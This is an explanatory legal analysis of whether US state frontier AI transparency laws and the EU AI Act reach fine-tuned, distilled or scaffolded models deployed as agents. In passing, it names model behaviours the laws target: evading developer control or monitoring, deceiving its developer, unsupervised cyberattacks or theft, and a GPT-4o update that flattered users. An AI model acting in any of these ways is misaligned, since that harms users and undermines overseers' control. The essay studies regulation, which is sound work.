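# Do frontier AI transparency duties cover fine-tuned and distilled models deployed as agents?

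## What do frontier transparency laws require, and of whom?

Frontier AI transparency laws require the companies that build the most capable AI models to publish how they test those models for severe risks and manage the risks they find. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws, and the European Union has a related scheme in its AI Act. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and most of Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) take effect on 1 January 2027. The three state laws share most of their wording because legislators in New York and Illinois modeled theirs on California's.

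The laws best fit a company that trains a model and offers it to the public itself, but many AI products are made differently. Suppose a lab trains a large general-purpose model. With the lab's permission, a software company trains it further on insurance claims so that it handles hospital paperwork better. A hospital group then connects the modified model to its billing system and email and lets it file and follow up on claims with little supervision. Which of the three has to publish something, and about what?

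### The technical terms

The lab's model is the base model, the one that later versions are made from. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts until the model gives useful outputs. Fine-tuning, which the software company did, is further training that changes an existing model's weights, usually for a narrower task. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure rates the attempt, and the weights shift towards whatever scored well. In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs or internal probabilities of a "teacher", which lets a smaller and cheaper model gain much of a larger one's ability. A model made from a base model in any of these ways is a derivative, though the three state laws have no such term for models.

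Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and modify. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model, sometimes with a fine-tuning service.

The hospital group built a scaffold without changing the model's weights. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A model with a scaffold is an agent, which can take a series of actions, such as writing files, using websites or passing work to other agents, with limited human direction.

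One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation in training or running a model, and the laws use the total number performed in training as a rough stand-in for the model's capability. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the official analysis that legislators had before them, mistakenly describes an earlier bill's threshold in operations "per second", which is a speed rather than a total. The state threshold is 10^26 operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take more than 3,000 years to reach it, and ten thousand such chips at full speed would take about four months.

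### Which models and developers the state laws cover

In AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the enacted text, a frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model, in turn, has to meet three conditions: broad training data, general-purpose output, and adaptability to many distinct tasks. The count takes in the original training run and also any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A frontier developer is a person who has trained such a model, or has begun to, with that much computing power. (Whose computing power counts when two companies train the same model in turn depends on the exact wording, which is slightly different in Illinois.)

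The second threshold is revenue. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, and the revenue may come from any business, so a small lab counts as large if its parent company's revenue exceeds the threshold.

Both thresholds resulted from bargaining. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and SB 53 followed the advice of a working group he then convened. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 53's author raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns, removed foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill, and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. New York's original law, which Governor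 Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, defined large developers by their spending on computing, required yearly audits, and barred those developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendments of 27 March 2026 removed all three provisions and adopted California's definitions.

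So the laws deliberately cover few companies. But California's legislators wrote in the statute's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be necessary. They also required the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer".

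### Catastrophic risk

The safety assessments in these laws concern one class of harm. Catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer, by building, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve a frontier model doing one of these things:

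- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out risks from information that is already public in much the same form, from lawful federal activity, and from a model "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

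The definition covers some agent behaviour, since a model can hardly commit a theft or a cyberattack unsupervised unless someone has given it tools. But the exclusion for other software applies to scaffolds, so harm that comes from the scaffold alone falls outside the definition. Everyday failures, such as a hospital agent that files false claims or emails a patient's records to the wrong person, fall far below the threshold.

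### What developers must publish

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website before, or at the same time as, it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. To deploy a model is to let someone outside the company use it, modify it, copy it or combine it with other software. Giving someone the model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count, and Illinois adds research to that exception. The basic report contains:

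- the developer's website and a way for a person to contact the developer;
- the model's release date;
- the languages it supports and the kinds of output it produces;
- its intended uses;
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

Besides this basic product information, a large frontier developer must include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took under its framework. Illinois also requires these summaries in machine-readable form. All three laws let the developer put the information in a system card, the longer account of a model's abilities, tests and safeguards that leading labs already publish.

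The framework is a standing document about the developer's practices, and only large frontier developers need one. It must describe how the developer:

- incorporates national, international and industry standards;
- sets and assesses the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
- applies mitigations on the basis of those assessments;
- reviews assessments and mitigations before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house;
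- uses third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
- updates the framework, and decides when a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report;
- secures unreleased weights against theft or tampering;
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
- governs itself internally so that all this happens;
- manages catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, including a model's circumvention of oversight.

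The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

None of these requirements sets a safety standard. As the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection put it, SB 53 requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks, without prescribing how well they must do it. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, defends mandatory transparency as the right place to start when the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is worded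 to be slightly more demanding: the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California and Illinois ask only how it "approaches" them. The strongest requirement in all three laws is that a large developer must comply with its own framework or face a penalty. This gives regulators something to enforce, but it also gives a cautious developer a reason to promise little.

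Frontier developers also have duties beyond publication. All of them must report critical safety incidents to the state and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they arrange another schedule. New York and Illinois require large developers to register, name their main owners and pay a share of the regulator's costs. California and Illinois protect employees who report catastrophic risks, while New York dropped its equivalent section in the March amendments.

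### Dates, deadlines and penalties

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law in force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Transparency reports begin | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Framework due | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having facts to reasonably believe, that one occurred | 72 hours from having facts to reasonably believe that one occurred |
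| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Agency that receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, with the Attorney General |

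Illinois's requirement for transparency reports takes effect on 1 January 2027. Section 99 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* brings the whole act into effect on that date. The subsections on the framework and on audits each set a later start date, but the subsection on transparency reports does not. This supports the reading in Wilson Sonsini (2026), which gives 2027 for most provisions and 2028 only for the framework and audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives 2027 for "disclosure" and 2028 for the framework and audits, but does not make clear which date applies to transparency reports.

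From 2027, a large developer in Illinois must summarise the risk assessments it made under its framework, but Illinois does not require it to have a framework until a year later. The gap probably has little practical effect, because the same developer will normally already need a framework for California.

Only four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents, and three of them require actual harm. These three are tampering with or theft of a frontier model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control over a model that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

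The penalties in the table apply only to large frontier developers. A company with $400 million in revenue that trains a frontier model must publish the basic report and report incidents, but none of the three statutes imposes a civil penalty if it fails to do so. New York and Illinois can separately charge $1,000 a day for failure to register. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Letitia James announced the enforcement unit on 17 November, and that registration for large developers has opened ahead of the 1 January deadline.

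Federal law could still displace these state laws. Cooley noted in the spring that the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws. Wilson Sonsini reported that the federal government had not challenged California's or New York's law by July, but thought Illinois's was more vulnerable to challenge because of its audit requirement. Meanwhile, similar measures are spreading to other states. Connecticut has adopted whistleblower protections with the same compute and revenue thresholds, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among the signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks.

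### The European scheme

The EU AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, roughly the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the European market under its own name. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build the model into their own systems, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk, meaning general-purpose models with the most advanced capabilities, must also evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The act presumes that a model has the most advanced capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold, regardless of the provider's revenue. Much of the documentation goes to regulators and business customers,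 whereas the state laws require companies to publish more of it online. Under EU guidance, a company that modifies someone else's model usually becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

### Who owes what in the hospital example

If the lab's model took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, the lab is a frontier developer and must provide a transparency report. Giving the model to the software company to modify already counts as deployment. If the lab is also large, it must provide the risk summaries and the framework too. The software company's duties depend on how much training it did and whether the lab's training counts towards the company's total.

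The duties in the three state laws attach to a developer and a model, not to every product built on the model. The hospital group trained no model, so none of the laws requires it to publish anything about its agent or report an incident, however much damage the agent might do. The group may still report an incident, as any member of the public can. New York's statute preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person was responsible for a harm, but it doesn't require that person to disclose anything.

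## When must the original developer report on its own modified model?

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, and again when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of that model. The rule on modified versions matters for agents because developers often make an agent's model by training an existing one further on coding or computer tasks. California and New York do not define "substantially modified". They require each large developer to describe its own test, and the published tests differ.

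### The wording of the trigger

Section 22757.12(c) of SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report on a "substantially modified" version of its own model. The statute, as reproduced by AGORA, defines twelve terms, including "deploy" and "model weight", but not "substantially modified". Instead, section 22757.12(a)(6) requires a large frontier developer to describe in its framework how it determines when its models are "substantially modified enough" to need a report. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act repeats both provisions and also leaves the phrase undefined. A smaller frontier developer, which doesn't need a framework, must interpret the phrase but doesn't have to publish a test.

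The statute is more naturally read as requiring a report for larger changes to a model but not for small ones, though it leaves the line between them undefined. Later training adds to the original compute count, so a further-trained version of a developer's own frontier model is itself a frontier model if it is still general-purpose. But if every such version were a "new frontier model" that needed a report, the words about modified versions would have no effect, and courts usually avoid such readings.

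California has no obvious way to clarify the rule. The phrase is not among the definitions that the Department of Technology reviews each year. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that late amendments removed the attorney general's power to change, by regulation, which developers the bill covered. Clarification may come first from New York, whose act has a section on rulemaking authority. From 2028, the state's new AI office must also include any recommended changes to the act in its annual report.

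### The developers' own tests

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the most explicit procedure. After a round of post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow a model's main training run), the company compares the new version with the last one that had a full risk assessment. It considers the new version's origin, size, types of input and output, and scores on general benchmarks. It requires another full assessment if the new version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if the company also believes the gain could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks. An example would be a version that reaches a dangerous capability level for the first time.

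That link to risk is new. In Google DeepMind's September 2025 version, a capability or performance gain was enough by itself to require reassessment. A model that became much better at translation would have needed reassessment under the older rule but probably would not under the current one. The change spares the company some pointless testing, but it makes the outcome depend more on the company's judgment and less on measurement.

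Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is the only one of the three frameworks compared here that requires a new report based on added compute. Meta commits to publish a preparedness report for a significant update if the update took substantially more compute than the total used for the last version it reported on, or if the model has crossed a risk threshold. It also commits to report on changes that materially increase dangerous capabilities, such as new tools and agent scaffolding. Meta gives no figure for a "substantial" increase, and it qualifies all of these commitments with "as appropriate". The first preparedness report, which Meta announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), was for Muse Spark, a new model.

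OpenAI has not stated a test for the California phrase. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designates as its SB 53 framework, has rules for updating a report, but they apply only to models subject to the EU AI Act. OpenAI updates the report on such a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example because further post-training has materially changed the model's capabilities. It also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. It considers an update unnecessary if capabilities have not materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if a more capable model will follow in less than a month.

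Where the same model is sold in Europe, these rules may produce much of what California requires, but the timing differs. OpenAI updates a European report "as appropriate" after completing a risk assessment, while SB 53 requires the report by the day of deployment. For all covered models, OpenAI says it may run lighter tests "from time to time", including when it releases an updated model, to decide whether the report needs an update. This is the closest OpenAI's framework comes to the description that section 22757.12(a)(6) requires.

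| Possible trigger | Google DeepMind | Meta | OpenAI (models under the EU AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added compute | Not a trigger | A substantial increase since the last report | Not a trigger |
| Capability gain | If it could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk | If material and in a risk area | If it materially undermines the basis for accepting the risk |
| New risk level | An example of a qualifying gain | A trigger by itself | No separate trigger |
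| Elapsed time | No fixed interval | No fixed interval | A decision every six months |
| New tools or scaffold | No separate trigger | If they materially increase capabilities in a risk area | If integration into OpenAI's systems materially increases risk |
| Result | A new full assessment | A new report | An updated report |

All three companies compare a new version with the last version they assessed or reported on. If they compared it only with the version immediately before it, they might never find a change large enough to report, even as small updates added up. Five successive gains of 5%, for example, come to about 28%.

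Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) proposes a federal rule under which developers would update system cards "if models are substantially modified", but it gives no test for this phrase, which it shares with the California law. xAI (2026) sorts the behaviours it evaluates into abuse potential, concerning propensities and dual-use capabilities. These categories indicate what a new assessment would measure, but not when one is due. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation research group METR, counts twelve companies with published safety policies, including Microsoft and Amazon. The state laws let every large frontier developer among them set its own test for substantial modification.

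### How the tests apply to real releases

Suppose a developer trains its general model further to make a coding agent. The training changes the weights and usually improves programming, a skill that also helps with finding and exploiting security flaws. Meta, for instance, typically tests for cybersecurity risk once a model can code to a certain standard. Under all three frameworks, whether the developer must report on the modified model would probably depend on the size and type of the capability gain, and often not on the amount of training. If the original model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and the coding version took another 2 × 10^24, total compute has risen by 1%, which is hard to call substantial even if the model has become much better at breaking into computers.

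Before SB 53 took effect, OpenAI documented two coding models in different formats. In September 2025, it covered GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 with further training for coding agents, in an addendum to the GPT-5 system card. Two months later, it published a separate system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. SB 53 seems to permit either format, since the required information may form part of a larger document. A large developer's addendum would still have to summarise any risk assessments that its framework required for the modified version. If the framework required none, the addendum might add little to the original card.

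A developer can also update a model without changing its name, and the statute makes no exception for this because the duty depends on what changed in the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and explained the failure in two blog posts, but issued no system card or addendum for it. This omission would probably have been lawful even under SB 53, because flattery is far from a catastrophic risk as the state laws define it.

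The episode does reveal a weakness in tests based on capability gains. An update can make a model more willing to help with a cyberattack without changing its skills. Google DeepMind's test for a new full assessment requires a gain in capability or performance, so such an update might not meet it. The company may also revise its risk assessments based on incidents and other evidence after release. Meta's separate rule on updating existing reports is broader because it covers any change in circumstances that materially alters the earlier risk assessment.

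Companies often try an update on a small share of users before a general release. Meta runs a preliminary assessment before such a trial if the model is likely to be more capable in a risk area than earlier ones, and it publishes the full report with the general release. SB 53 allows the report to wait until then if the company is mainly using the trial to evaluate the model, because such a trial does not count as deployment. If the company is mainly offering users a better product, the trial arguably does count, which would make the report due when the trial starts.

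A longer-reasoning mode, which lets a model work through more intermediate steps before it answers, may need no new training. The extra computation takes place when someone uses the model, so it doesn't count toward the statutory threshold, which covers only training compute. Yet with the same weights, the model may solve problems it failed at before. Google DeepMind tries to allow for this by giving models suitable amounts of computation during its evaluations, but its routine check for capability changes follows a round of post-training, so a mode that involves no training might not prompt a check. Meta's rule on significant changes that increase capabilities is general enough to include such a mode.

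SB 53 is least clear about a new scaffold around unchanged weights. The act defines an artificial intelligence model broadly, as an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and a complete agent could fit that description. But the act's definition of deployment and its exclusions from catastrophic risk both treat other software as separate from the model. The more natural reading is that a new scaffold does not modify the model and so requires no new report.

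Meta's test includes scaffolds. OpenAI's European rules include integrations into its own systems, and OpenAI's framework treats the result of one round of capability testing as a lower bound because scaffolds and testing methods keep improving. On that view, a report can become outdated even if the model hasn't changed.

### Should developers set their own test?

The best argument for letting developers set their own test for when a modified model needs a new report is that any fixed test would probably measure the wrong thing. Compute is the easiest quantity to write into law, but a small amount of fine-tuning can add a dangerous skill or remove a safeguard, a large amount can do neither, and a scaffold uses no training compute. Methods also change quickly. Google DeepMind revised its test within seven months, and Meta keeps no fixed set of evaluations because the appropriate tests change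 as models improve. Anthropic argues for "flexible, lightweight requirements" that can adapt as the industry agrees on good practice. Developers also update models constantly, so a strict trigger that required a report on every update could make the important reports hard to find.

The company with the most to lose from a report decides whether one is due. The published tests use words such as "material", "meaningful" and "substantial" without giving numbers, and Google DeepMind's also depends on what the company believes about the risk. The Substack review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the update an improvement overall but finds that the framework "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability". The same release could also require a report at one company but not at another, which makes their records hard to compare.

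A company can also loosen its test without drawing much attention. The list of changes in Google DeepMind's current framework does not mention the added condition about risk, unless "more detail on our risk management process" covers it. SB 53's duty to justify material changes to a framework is of limited help, because the law does not define "material" either.

The objection seems stronger when applied to a developer's decision not to report than to its choice of methods. There are good reasons to let developers choose how they measure a change in risk, but those reasons do not explain why a decision that no report is due can stay private. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a developer to publish such a decision or the test results behind it, so outsiders see only that a new version appeared without a report.

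### Legal checks

The main legal check is the developer's duty to follow its own framework. If Meta releases a scaffold that materially increases a model's hacking ability and publishes no report, California could seek a penalty for breaching the framework, even if the scaffold does not make the model "substantially modified" under the statute. Meta could reply that its list applies only "as appropriate".

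Omitting the test is also risky. New York's attorney general may seek a penalty if a large developer fails to publish a "compliant" document, and a framework that doesn't describe how the developer identifies substantial modifications is arguably not compliant. In California, the law firm Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* gives failure to publish or update the framework as an example of a potential violation. The maximum penalty there, which legislators cut from $10 million to $1 million while the bill was pending, is small for a company large enough to face it.

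The ban on materially false or misleading statements also covers what a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether it complies with its framework. A company that called an update minor after its own tests had found a large jump in hacking ability could break this rule. The rule would be harder to apply to a company that released the update without comment, because it covers statements. The attorney general might argue that the old report, still online under the same model name, had become misleading. The company would have a defence if it had made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances.

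Most of the evidence in such a case would be inside the company. Because there are no outside audits in either state, whistleblowers may be the most likely source of that evidence, but California's whistleblower protection for employees does not cover contractors.

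## Does a company that fine-tunes someone else's model take on the duties?

On the better reading of the California and New York laws, a company that fine-tunes another developer's model usually does not take on the duties. It becomes a frontier developer only if its own training reaches the 10^26 threshold, which few companies can afford. But one sentence in both statutes gives some support to the opposite view, that all the computing used to train the base model counts toward the company's total. On that view, even brief fine-tuning could make a company a frontier developer. Different problems arise for a company that already trains frontier models of its own, and for a lab that fine-tunes its model for a customer.

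### The two definitions

SB 53 defines the model and the developer separately. Section 22757.11(i) sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations, including those used in the original training run and in later modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

Section 22757.11(h) defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the specifications in subdivision (i). The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act repeats both definitions almost word for word. Illinois words its law slightly differently, so arguments that rely on exact phrases may not apply there.

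On the own-compute reading, a company takes on the duties only if it has itself used, or intends to use, the required computing power. On the cumulative reading, the computing power used to train the base model counts towards the modifier's total, even though another company trained it.

### The argument for the cumulative reading

The counting sentence includes "computing for the original training run" and does not require that the same company did that run. The later words "the developer applies" describe only the modifications, since nobody applies an original training run to a preceding model. The "preceding foundation model" need not be the developer's own either. Subdivision (h) then measures the person's computing power against the specifications in subdivision (i), which arguably include the whole counting sentence. On that reading, a company that fine-tunes a model already above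 the threshold has trained a frontier model, and the original run counts toward the company's total, which puts it above 10^26 operations.

The cumulative reading, which counts the original model's training compute together with the fine-tuning compute, also closes a fine-tuning loophole. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) list fine-tuning among the legal loopholes in the compute thresholds of an earlier federal executive order and the EU AI Act. Justin Curl, a law student who advises New Mexico's attorney general on technology, thinks SB 53 favours cumulative counting (*California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, 2025). He warns that otherwise application developers such as Cursor and Harvey could fine-tune open-weight models and deploy models with abilities at or near the frontier, with little oversight.

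### Why the own-compute reading is stronger

The best evidence for the own-compute reading is the phrase "the person has used". When a company downloads a finished model, another company has already used the computing power that trained it. If the original training run counted towards the total of every company that later modified the model, this condition would add almost nothing, because anyone who had trained a frontier model would meet it.

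A supporter of the cumulative reading could reply that the condition is there for unfinished models, since a developer partway through a training run may not have passed 10^26 yet. That explains the words "intends to use" but not "has used". It also doesn't explain why the drafters tied the computing power to a person instead of referring to the total the model would take.

By contrast, every phrase has an effect under the own-compute reading. The counting sentence applies when one developer trains a model in stages. A lab that uses 8 × 10^25 operations in its main training run and 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning has used 1.1 × 10^26 in total. Without the sentence, the lab might argue that neither stage crossed the threshold. The words "the developer applies" also mean that a lab does not become a frontier developer because strangers fine-tune its model.

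The bill's history supports the same reading. In the draft that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered in July 2025, the compute test covered anyone who had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. The count included modifications "to a preceding foundation model", whoever made them. By September, the drafters had tied the computing power to a particular company by adding "the person has used" to the definition of the developer and "the developer applies" to the sentence on how to count computing power.

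The September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a frontier developer as someone who has trained or plans to train a frontier model and "has access to the level of compute required". The description is loose, because a developer can have access to compute without using it, but it treats the developer's own resources as a separate requirement.

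Another section of SB 53 fits this reading. Each year, the Department of Technology must consider whether the definition of "frontier developer" still applies to developers of frontier models "who are themselves at the frontier". The phrase implies that a company can develop a frontier model without being at the frontier. A company that makes small changes to another lab's model fits that description well.

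The cumulative reading also has consequences that legislators probably didn't intend. A student who fine-tuned a large open-weight model on a few hundred examples and posted the result online could have to publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents to the state. Yet one of the act's stated aims is to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The student might also not be able to find out whether the law applied, because the original developer may not have disclosed how much computing power it used. Curl notes that Alibaba did not disclose this for Qwen, its family of open-weight models. Under the own-compute reading, a modifier needs to check only its own records.

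The answer is still uncertain because (h) cross-references (i), a difficulty the drafters could have removed by writing that the person's own computing power had to exceed the threshold. But the two definitions fit together well if (i) measures how much training a model has had and (h) measures how much of that training a particular person did. On this reading, a fine-tuned model can be a frontier model even if the company that fine-tuned it is not a frontier developer.

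### Three worked cases

In each of these cases, one company trains the base model and an unrelated company modifies it.

| Base model | Added by the modifier | Total | Own-compute reading | Cumulative reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^24 | 3.02 × 10^26 | Modifier not covered | Modifier covered |
| 7 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 | Neither company covered | Modifier covered |
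| 3 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^26 | Modifier covered | Modifier covered |

The first case is the most like ordinary commercial fine-tuning, although its 2 × 10^24 operations would still take ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, a little over two days. The modifier has done less than 1% of the total training. On the own-compute reading, it has reached only 2% of the threshold and has no duties, while the base model's developer must still report on the base model. On the cumulative reading, the modifier is a frontier developer and must publish a report when it deploys its version.

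The second case shows a weakness in the own-compute reading. The finished model took more than 10^26 operations to train, so it is a frontier model, but under this reading neither company did enough of the training to be a frontier developer, so neither has to publish anything. On the cumulative reading, the modifier becomes a frontier developer. The first company does not, because its own model took only 7 × 10^25 operations and it did not do the later training.

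The gap may be narrower in New York, where the New York State Senate's text defines a "person" to include a joint venture or a "group of persons acting in concert". If the two companies planned the training together, the state could treat them as one person that used 1.2 × 10^26 operations. SB 53 does not define "person". It counts affiliates' revenue when determining whether a developer is large, but its compute test does not mention affiliates. A parent company could therefore try to avoid the law by splitting a training run with its subsidiary. A California court might reject this arrangement, but the definitions do not expressly prevent it.

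In the third case, the modifier is a frontier developer with the usual duties under both readings, even though another company did most of the work. The modifier has used more than 10^26 operations of its own, and the counting sentence includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in training.

The cumulative reading also has a limit, because a frontier model must first be a foundation model, which the act defines partly as one "designed for generality of output". The company in the hospital example could argue that a model fine-tuned to process insurance claims no longer fits that definition, so the company has not trained a frontier model under any method of counting. The state could reply that the weights still contain nearly all of the base model's general ability. The company's argument would be much weaker if it sold the model as a general coding or office assistant.

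### Who disagrees, and what is at stake

Neil Chilson's *More on SB 53* (2025), an essay critical of the bill from the final weeks before it passed, gives the clearest statement that fine-tuners are exempt. Chilson writes that the bill places "no obligations on downstream entities" that fine-tune someone else's foundation model, because the person who trains the model, "not someone else", must have used the computing power. A reader disputes this in a comment below the essay, quoting the bill's sentence on counting computing power and asking why the original training run wouldn't count for a company that fine-tunes the model.

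Chilson has the better answer for ordinary fine-tuning, because the reader quotes the definition of the model and overlooks the separate condition on the person. But Chilson's statement is too broad, since the company in the third case above fine-tunes someone else's model and is still a frontier developer.

Law firms have been more cautious. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune, retrain or otherwise materially modify frontier models to check whether the RAISE Act covers them. It also warns that later training could push a model over the threshold even if the original run did not. This is sensible advice for a client, but it leaves open which of the two readings is correct.

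Some summaries of the law omit the words about who does the training. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the compute count as including any later modifications "applied to the model", without mentioning the developer. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* refers to "cumulative compute" from initial training and later modifications. Both are reasonable descriptions of how to classify a model, but a reader who relied on them alone might conclude that everyone who modifies the model inherits the total. Curl's argument for cumulative counting has the same weakness because it relies on the list of training stages and doesn't discuss the condition in (h).

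The disagreement matters most for large companies outside the AI industry. A small company that wrongly assumed it was exempt would face no civil penalty, but a company with more than $500 million in revenue could face one and would also need a framework. Chilson cites an estimate that about 9,100 American companies had sales above that level in 2024, and expects customizing a licensed model to become the usual way for large companies to use frontier AI. Curl gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Qwen extensively. Under the cumulative reading, Airbnb might become a large frontier developer if it fine-tuned a sufficiently large Qwen model for customer service.

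Neither state appears to have published guidance on the question. The California Department of Technology's web page on its review of the definitions, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, reproduces them without interpreting them. The department invited the public to suggest changes until 1 June 2026. As of August, the State of California's official listing, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no recommendations from the department, which can only advise the legislature on changes. New York could act faster by using its rulemaking authority, which Cooley calls "broad".

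### Modifiers that already train frontier models

A company that has trained its own frontier model may owe a report on another company's model even if it adds very little training. Suppose Company A has trained a frontier model and then downloads Company B's open-weight model, which took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. Company A fine-tunes B's model with 2 × 10^24 operations and sells access to the result. This fine-tuning would not make Company A a frontier developer, but it already is one because of its own model.

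The reporting duty in section 22757.12(c)(1) covers new frontier models and substantially modified versions of "an existing frontier model". It doesn't require the existing model to be the developer's own. The drafters wrote "its frontier models" elsewhere in the act, including in the rules on incident reports, internal use and misleading statements, so a court could infer that they left out "its" here on purpose. On that reading, Company A must report on its version of B's model if the modification is substantial.

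The opposing argument relies on section 22757.12(a)(6), which requires large developers to describe their own test for substantial modification. It refers to "its frontier models", which suggests that the drafters were thinking of a developer's own models throughout. The literal reading is also surprisingly broad. A cloud company that trained its own frontier models and also sold access to a rival's new one might have to publish a second report on the rival's model, even if it hadn't changed that model.

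A sensible position lies between these two. Once Company A changes the weights and offers the new version under its own name, that version is reasonably one of A's frontier models. A company that only resells an unmodified model has a much weaker connection to it. This interpretation would require a report from Company A but not from the reseller, although the statute does not expressly draw that line. The RAISE Act has the same wording and so the same uncertainty.

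If Company A is a large developer, it could not simply copy B's risk summaries into its report, because those summarise assessments done under B's framework. But if A's framework covered only models A trained from scratch, A might have no assessments of its own to summarise. A would have a stronger legal position if its framework stated how it handles models from other developers.

### Outsiders' changes and the original developer

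Chilson also fears that SB 53 will burden the developer of a base model when outsiders change it. The rule covers substantially modified versions, but Chilson asks, "modified by whom?" An open-weight developer may never learn that someone has changed its model, and the person responsible may be anonymous. SB 53 appears to Chilson to make the original developer responsible anyway, and Chilson proposes adding a sentence to exclude modifications by unaffiliated third parties.

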